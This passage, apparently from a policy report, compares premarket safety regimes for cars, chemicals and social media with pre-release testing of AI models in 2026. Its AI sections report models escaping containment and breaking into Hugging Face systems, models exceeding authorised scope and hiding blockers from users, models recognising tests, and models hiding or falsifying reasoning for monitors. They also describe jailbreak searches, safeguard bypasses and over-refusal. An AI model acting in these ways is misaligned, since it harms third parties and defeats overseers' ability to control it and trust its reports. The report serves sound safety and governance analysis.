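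The Act let the government set safety standards, but it did not require anyone to approve a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail or turn out to have a dangerous defect. A new model can therefore reach thousands of buyers before the government tests it.

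In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a car. It submits the design to a national authority, and an approved laboratory carries out or witnesses the tests. The certificate is then valid in every member country. Requiring approval should catch more faults before sale, but the manufacturer can choose which country to apply to, and the authorities compete for the work, which gives them a reason to be accommodating.

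Approval before sale can also fail, as it did with Volkswagen. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Regulators had approved the cars in Europe and in the United States, where new cars need a certificate for emissions before sale, though not for crash safety. The first good evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who had measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. The European Union later required its members to test more cars already on the market.

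American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. The rate had been falling for decades before the Act, so the Act did not cause all of the decline. Peltzman, the economist who attacked the 1962 drug law, argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks and cancelled out the benefit. Few researchers now think the effect is that large. The government estimates that safety equipment saved about 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Car makers could have fitted seat belts much earlier, since aeroplanes had had them for decades.

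### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is the fullest American example of premarket notification without approval. It covered most chemicals other than foods, drugs, cosmetics and pesticides, which had their own laws. About 62,000 substances already in use went onto an official inventory, and companies could keep selling them without review. Anyone who wanted to make a chemical not on the list had to tell the EPA 90 days beforehand.

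| | From 1976 | From 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker of a new chemical must send | Its identity, planned uses and any test results the company already has | The same, but the EPA can order more tests without first showing a risk |
| If the EPA does nothing | The maker could start after 90 days | The maker has to wait for a decision |
| Chemicals already in use | They stayed on sale unless the EPA showed an unreasonable risk | They stay on sale while the EPA reviews them, beginning with those it considers most urgent |
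| What a restriction must do | Control the risk in the way that burdens industry least | Remove any unreasonable risk, which the EPA must judge without considering cost |

Like the chemicals law, the drug law of 1938 let a product through if officials stayed silent, but only the drug law required the company to test the product first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15 percent of notices under the chemicals law included any health or safety test results. Companies that skipped testing had no results to submit, and testing might reveal problems they would have to report.

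To order tests, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that people would be exposed to a lot of it. Danger was hard to show without tests, so the agency's scientists compared each new molecule with similar ones they already knew about. This was sensible, but it was least reliable for the most unusual chemicals. Notification did have some effect. Of the roughly 32,000 new chemicals the agency had reviewed by 2005, it had taken some action to reduce the risks from about 3,500, or one in nine.

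The agency had much less success with chemicals already on the inventory. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome option. Asbestos was already one of the best-documented industrial causes of cancer, so the agency had little hope of restricting chemicals with less evidence against them. The inventory also included PFOA, a long-lasting chemical used to make non-stick coatings. In 2006 manufacturers agreed to phase it out, when it was already in the blood of nearly all Americans.

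Congress amended the law in 2016 with support from both parties and from the chemical industry, which disliked the growing number of separate state rules. Before anyone can make a new chemical for sale, the EPA must now decide whether it is likely to present an unreasonable risk. In effect, this turned notification into approval, much as the 1962 amendments had done for drugs. But companies still do not have to supply a standard set of tests. The European Union, by contrast, has since 2007 required companies to register any chemical, old or new, that they make or import in quantities of more than a tonne a year, and to supply safety data for it.

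The change has delayed new chemicals. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA usually completed fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days. Manufacturers complain that the delays keep old chemicals in use when safer replacements are ready. They have a point, because only old chemicals can stay on sale while the EPA reviews them.

### Social media

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004, spread to other colleges over the next two years, and admitted the general public in September 2006. No authority reviewed it, and no law required the company to look for harm. The site expanded in stages, but nobody monitored the students' health for signs of trouble before it opened to the next group.

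In 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used that expansion as an experiment, comparing surveys from colleges that got Facebook early with surveys from those that got it later. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as it does when people lose a job. The data had existed since the 2000s, so someone could have found this much earlier.

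Other evidence is more mixed. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. They became slightly happier but knew less about the news. Both studies concern adults, but the public debate is mostly about children. In internal Facebook research that a former employee leaked in 2021, 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Researchers still disagree about how much social media has contributed to the rise in teenage depression.

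The harm was clearer in Myanmar, where soldiers and nationalists used Facebook to stir up hatred of the Rohingya minority before and during the mass killings of 2017. Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent this. A laboratory test in California is unlikely to have predicted such use. Staff who could read Burmese and monitor posts might well have noticed it, but the company had very few of them.

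Regulation of social media came late. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, makes the largest platforms assess their risks every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later agreed to withdraw them permanently. Australia went further in December 2025 by requiring platforms to keep out children under 16.

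### Attempts to count the cases

Neither these four examples nor the successes in earlier sections are a fair sample. Leaded petrol is famous because it went so badly. A few researchers have tried to collect cases more systematically.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for false alarms, cases where governments restricted something that turned out to be safe. For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, they gathered 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, and judged that only four were. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists had not settled the matter, or no government had imposed a restriction. This suggests that the critics' favourite examples were poor ones, but the 88 cases came from published complaints, which would miss products that companies quietly dropped.

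AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, has looked for some of those missing products. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related work, then try to establish how much value people gave up and why. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated.

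| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate | International organisations and large countries | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents served as warnings |
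| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics committees | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics committees had more reason to fear causing harm than causing delay |

The estimates are rough, since the top of each range is ten times the bottom, but they still support the claim that people sometimes give up very large benefits out of caution. Those benefits can include saved lives, as with gene drives against malaria.

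It is often hard to tell whether ethical concern was the real reason for holding back. Several countries built fewer reactors than they had planned because reactors were expensive, and public opposition was only one cause of the expense. Not everyone held back, either. In 2021, for example, British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the COVID-19 virus.

AI Impacts also lists eleven plausible cases that it has not investigated, including human genetic engineering, airships and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. Midgley helped to invent CFCs as well as leaded petrol. Companies sold CFCs for about half a century before governments agreed to phase them out, so they are an example of late restraint rather than of a technology people never pursued.

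The larger problem is that the project looks only for cases of restraint. To work out how often people resist a tempting technology, researchers would also need to count the times they gave in, and they have no agreed list of technologies to count from. The 1976 chemical inventory is one of the few nearly complete lists of any kind, and all 62,000 chemicals on it reached the market before the law required anyone to review them. Early safeguards would look extremely rare if each chemical counted as a technology, but the whole chemical industry could also count as a single case, alongside drugs, aircraft and reactors.

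## What AI developers do before releasing a model

In 2019 the research laboratory OpenAI released a language model called GPT-2 in stages so that it could look for harm before moving to the next stage. Facebook had also expanded in stages, but nobody looked for harm between them.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an invented opening sentence, the model could continue with a plausible news story. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version with 124 million weights and held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

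Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the August version's 6.72, so releasing it added little to the risk. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

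In August two graduates of Brown University published their own copy of OpenAI's full model, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's decision to hold back the full model had therefore delayed public access to such a model by about six months. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and had found it difficult, though possible, to coordinate with other laboratories.

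Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2, and the lack of known misuse does not show whether they were right. The model's writing may have been too poor to help a propagandist much. Misuse could also have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the copies they downloaded. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only as a hosted service.

### Thresholds set in advance

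Large developers now use safety frameworks to decide which dangers to test for. OpenAI's main one, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. It describes three tiers for most of these risks.

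| Danger | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps about as much as public sources, or assists with known methods | Lets a small group do much more, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
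| Loss of human control | Completes complex tasks less well than an expert, and deceives only when heavily prompted | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts and can work for long periods without monitors reliably detecting it |

OpenAI has not yet set such tiers for manipulation, which includes covert political campaigns. It expects to deal with this mainly by monitoring models after release. That is reasonable because the harm depends heavily on who uses a model and where, as it did with Facebook in Myanmar, but monitoring can detect a campaign only after it has begun.

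OpenAI places a model in a tier by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can give serious help with a harmful task or carry it out itself. A low score can help rule out a higher tier. If a model scores high, experts and outside organisations examine it more closely, because the score alone does not prove that the model has reached a higher tier. OpenAI treats any result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to make it do more. When OpenAI could not rule out a higher tier, it has sometimes assumed that the model had reached that tier.

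OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then makes recommendations, and the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI says it will not release the model without further safeguards if the risk is too high.

OpenAI's process is a form of self-certification. Microwave oven manufacturers also certify their own products, but against a limit that the FDA wrote. OpenAI wrote its own tiers and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached one. Its account of how it assesses risk does not specify the test scores that prompt closer review, or a minimum number of testers or weeks of testing. Without those figures, outsiders would struggle to show that OpenAI had rushed a review.

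### Refusals, filters and monitoring

Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hacking, biological weapons, the model's medical answers and its behaviour with users under 18.

Before release, testers attack the model, a practice called red-teaming. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For GPT-5.6, which came out in mid-2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI's own experts and outside testers also looked for jailbreaks, and the company planned to continue the automated search after release.

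Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. If they overdo it, the model refuses harmless ones too, much as a gun-blocking printer might refuse to print a bracket. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that Astra was better at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the earlier model. The test requests came from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users its systems flagged as high risk.

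Separate programs called classifiers can block a request or an answer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that check the model's internal calculations for signs of hacking. OpenAI also searches past activity for abuse, to investigate and stop the people responsible. This monitoring does not undo an answer the model has already given, but serious misuse usually takes many requests. OpenAI says it has placed barriers throughout the steps that lead to severe harm, so someone who completes one step may still fail at the next.

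Suppose, for illustration, that trained refusals, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss one harmful request in ten. If they fail independently, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. Independence is doubtful, though, because a jailbreak that disguises the purpose of a request might get past all of them, just as one flock of birds can disable two sensors on an aircraft.

Developers often give a new model to a small group first. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request, and promised general access within weeks in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that all paying ChatGPT subscribers would get it "over the coming days". A few days may be enough to discover a new jailbreak, but they would not reveal a harm that emerges slowly,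 like that of the painkiller Vioxx.

### Models held back in 2026

In 2026, developers restricted or withheld several models, including Astra, because of results from their own tests. In each case the developer made the decision itself.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected partners, mainly technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools. The restriction made sense because the ability to find flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and defenders need time to install repairs. It also meant Anthropic decided whose software got this help first.

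On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model with the most dangerous functions blocked. Users could ask Astra to check code for weaknesses but not to write software that exploits them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to give trusted users more of the blocked functions later.

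The two days are a little misleading, because OpenAI had warned in early August that Astra might reach this level and had been testing it since. Even so, the decision shows how much OpenAI relies on refusals and filters to keep millions of users from accessing a dangerous ability that the model still has.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would exceed its instructions. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But on 28 September the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its own tests Astra strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese report based on AFP.

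Both results could be correct, since the tests were different. OpenAI had designed its test after an incident with earlier models, and its training may have fixed that kind of behaviour without fixing others. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would have had too favourable a view of the model.

That same week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Thanh Niên, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not good enough at staying within its permitted scope or at telling users what work it had done. These faults are serious in a model that works unsupervised for hours, because its owner relies on its report to know what it did.

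The delay was short, and seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two newer models. The card has a section on "blocker deception", which apparently means hiding an obstacle that kept the model from finishing a task.

Safeguards also take computing power that a company could use to build better models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing for safety monitoring at OpenAI at about 20 percent during development. If that is right, the monitoring costs much more than the search for jailbreaks.

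### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's models did serious harm while the company was still testing them. It wanted to measure how well they could hack, so it had reduced their safeguards to keep them from refusing.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models were running as agents, which could use software and take many steps on their own. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and, without anyone telling them to, into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for people to download.

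Filters on customers' requests and bans on abusive accounts could not have prevented this, since no customer was involved. The case is closer to the escape of engineered bacteria that biologists feared in 1975. The NIH rules combined secure laboratories with weakened bacteria, whereas OpenAI had reduced the safeguards inside its models and was relying on containment.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models got into real organisations' systems during tests, eWeek reports. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim.

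Earlier in July, OpenAI had another warning that its tests were missing failures, after it let some of its staff use a model designed to work on hard problems for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model's persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Staff saw new kinds of failure, and OpenAI paused access. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company used the failures to design new tests, then restored limited use under monitoring. This staged release inside the company worked better than the July hacking test because people were watching and could stop the model.

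Isolation failed again on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of a safety policy that OpenAI published in November. Since the Hugging Face attack, the company has rebuilt its research systems with several layers of isolation and cut its training environments off from the live internet. It has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though a person or monitoring program must first notice the problem.

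OpenAI's policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers research and internal use as well as release. OpenAI now also wants developers to prepare structured safety documents before they continue a major training run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough which aviation and nuclear power already use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI called them an aspiration and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as in those industries, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Reactor designers in the 1940s also had little experience to draw on, but an independent committee could tell them that their analysis was inadequate.

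### Promises and outside checks

AI developers can change the safety rules they set for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not make its models safe enough, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

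The argument has some merit, as the quick copying of GPT-2 showed. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, and the new policy no longer includes a promise to pause in that situation. Drug companies in a close race all still have to finish their trials.

Outside assessors could make such promises easier to check. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests whether models deceive their developers, both examined Astra before its release. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other evaluators, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four evaluators can see some of the company's source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to its researchers.

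Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether monitoring would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect what it can conclude.

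The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He is right that access to "some" resources is less than an employee has, but it is still far more than the FAA had when Boeing withheld its simulator result. More importantly, Apollo can only publish its findings and has no equivalent of the FAA's power to refuse to certify an aircraft.

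Outside tests have also found weaknesses in products already on sale. *Artificial Intelligence*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) released in November, reports that investigators bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the investigators had run too few trials to compare the four products, according to MeriTalk, and the companies said they were strengthening their safeguards.

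### Models that recognise a test

Test results can mislead because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to do this, but a model can learn to do it without anyone intending it, since training rewards whatever scores well.

OpenAI discussed the limits of fixed tests in a post on 3 December, which РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes in Ukrainian. Fixed tests help compare one model with the next, but they cover only known dangers, and models can come to recognise the tests. The company therefore combines them with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that look for bad behaviour.

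OpenAI made the mildly reassuring finding that models that reasoned more about how they were being judged obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. So a model that recognises a test does not always behave better in it. But the finding covers only warnings, and a model might still behave well in other tests and badly afterwards.

Some of the people who build these models doubt that tests and monitoring can keep up. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe that these can be released safely. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think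 researchers can solve these problems, while others want companies to stop training new models.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter, but the companies' own reports of escaped agents and failed tests make the concern credible. *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, from Tom's Hardware, also reports that a former OpenAI safety employee has urged AI companies to bring in experts from nuclear engineering and aviation.

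OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good response to people inside the companies who want to reserve the most powerful models for internal use. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from models that no customer could use.

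On 30 November the leaders of both companies called for tighter controls on advanced AI and pointed to their own recent pauses (Grande, 2026). OpenAI proposed that leading developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they can monitor what their models do. OpenAI also said it would be better to give up superhuman AI than to risk losing control of it. Shared rules would ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited in February if the other leading developers agreed to follow them.

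## Government testing of AI models and proposals for approval before release

No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless used an export order to take one leading model off the market and an informal request to delay another. Britain tests models but cannot stop their release. The European Union can withdraw a model but does not approve it beforehand, while China reviews chatbots before the public can use them. Some scientists and campaigners want the United States to set up a formal approval system like the ones for drugs and nuclear reactors.

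### Voluntary testing in the United States

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a small testing centre in the Commerce Department examine their major new models before and after release. The department extended these agreements to other large developers in May 2026. The agreements are voluntary, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the early ones did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

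The White House took a much closer interest after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software flaws. In May, thezvi wrote in *AI #167* that the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos, and that the presidential adviser Kevin Hassett had compared the checks he had in mind to the FDA's.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a process that works roughly like this:

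1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of how well the model can hack.
2. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to any other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can protect important systems, such as power grids, from attack.

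A developer can decline any of these steps, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. The 30-day period was apparently a compromise, since a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

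This is weaker than the 1938 rule for new drugs, which made companies file their safety tests before they could sell a drug. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. There are also no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is valuable. The federation proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would take extra time but let someone outside the NSA see the evidence without making hacking methods public.

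Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August. The White House official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

### Two releases that the government held up

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger power, export controls. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use two of its models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). One was Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. The other was Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public a few days earlier.

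The government said a partner company had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but the order covered even its own foreign employees, and the company took both models offline for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side explained what had changed in the model, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

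OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to US officials for about a month before its release and, at their request, launched it on 26 June with only around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". The Commerce Department's centre ran more tests, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

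OpenAI went along with the request, but its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. In 2023 he had told a Senate committee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models. The two positions are compatible because a licensing agency can publish its conditions and apply them to every company.

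Dean Ball, who worked on the administration's AI strategy and is now at OpenAI, made a similar complaint in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials running it. He expected the officials to keep refusing general release until they had a safety standard, but they cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within about two weeks of his essay. They did so without publishing a standard, so the next developer knew little more about what to prepare.

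When Frances Kelsey delayed approval of thalidomide, the law set her deadline and specified what the company had to prove, and she had to write down what was missing. Anthropic had none of these protections. It was already in a legal fight with the administration because in March the defence secretary had designated it a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. A judge later paused the designation. There is no evidence that this dispute influenced the June order, but without published criteria it is hard to rule out.

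### The testing centre's budget and independence

The Commerce Department's centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026). By comparison, NuScale expected to pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission $45 million to review one reactor design. The NSA can draw on far more resources for its hacking tests, but the centre needs to recruit people who could earn much more at the companies whose models they test.

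The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre has stopped publishing its test results, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

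Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that might embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen. The Atomic Energy Commission had money and influence, but it still overruled its safety committee when it wanted a reactor built.

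On 29 September leading AI companies voluntarily committed at the White House to measures including internal controls and outside assessors. The administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. In early October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). That was a firmer demand than the president had made before, but it concerns what companies do after an incident.

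### Britain's tests without a veto

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, has more money and experience than the American centre but no legal power over developers. In spring 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness. AISI could not test the final version properly, and OpenAI released it anyway, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

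The tests probably made GPT-5.5 safer, since OpenAI repaired a flaw it might otherwise have missed. But AISI had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the repair worked, whereas an aircraft maker that failed a flight test would have to show the regulator that its repair worked before it got a certificate.

AISI's access to new models also depends on the US government. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The administration reversed its policy the next month, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked by a reporter whether the agreement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had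 to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

Britain could reduce this dependence by legally requiring models to be tested before they are sold there. Companies might then launch late in Britain or not at all, a risk that is smaller for the European Union because its market is so large.

### Legal duties in Europe, the American states and China

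The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed that threshold. The developer has to test the model, reduce any severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most of the large American developers have signed a code of practice under which they send the Commission a safety report on each new model by the time they release it.

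Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine models, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, but they must notify the Commission, and it can intervene after release.

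California's law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can now sue a developer for breaking its own published promises, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's first version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers rewrote it to follow California's more closely.

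China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file it with regulators. Although the process is called filing, regulators test the model themselves and can reject the filing. By the end of March 2025, they had accepted filings for 346 services.

A Chinese technical standard issued in 2024 sets out how developers should assess a model. They draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Most of the 31 risks concern politics, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights.

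| | Before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | None under the June order, but officials have used export controls and informal requests |
| Britain | Voluntary tests by AISI | None |
| European Union | Compulsory risk assessment, and a safety report from companies that signed the code | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
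| California | A published framework and risk report | None |
| China | Security assessment and filing for public services | Regulators can refuse the filing |

The Chinese system shows that a government can review hundreds of chatbots before launch. This is possible partly because officials have decided what counts as a pass. A 90 percent pass mark may be tolerable in a test for offensive answers, but it would be useless in a test for instructions on making a pathogen, where one good answer could be enough. The Chinese rules also exempt models that a company uses only for research or its own work.

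### Calls for licences and approval

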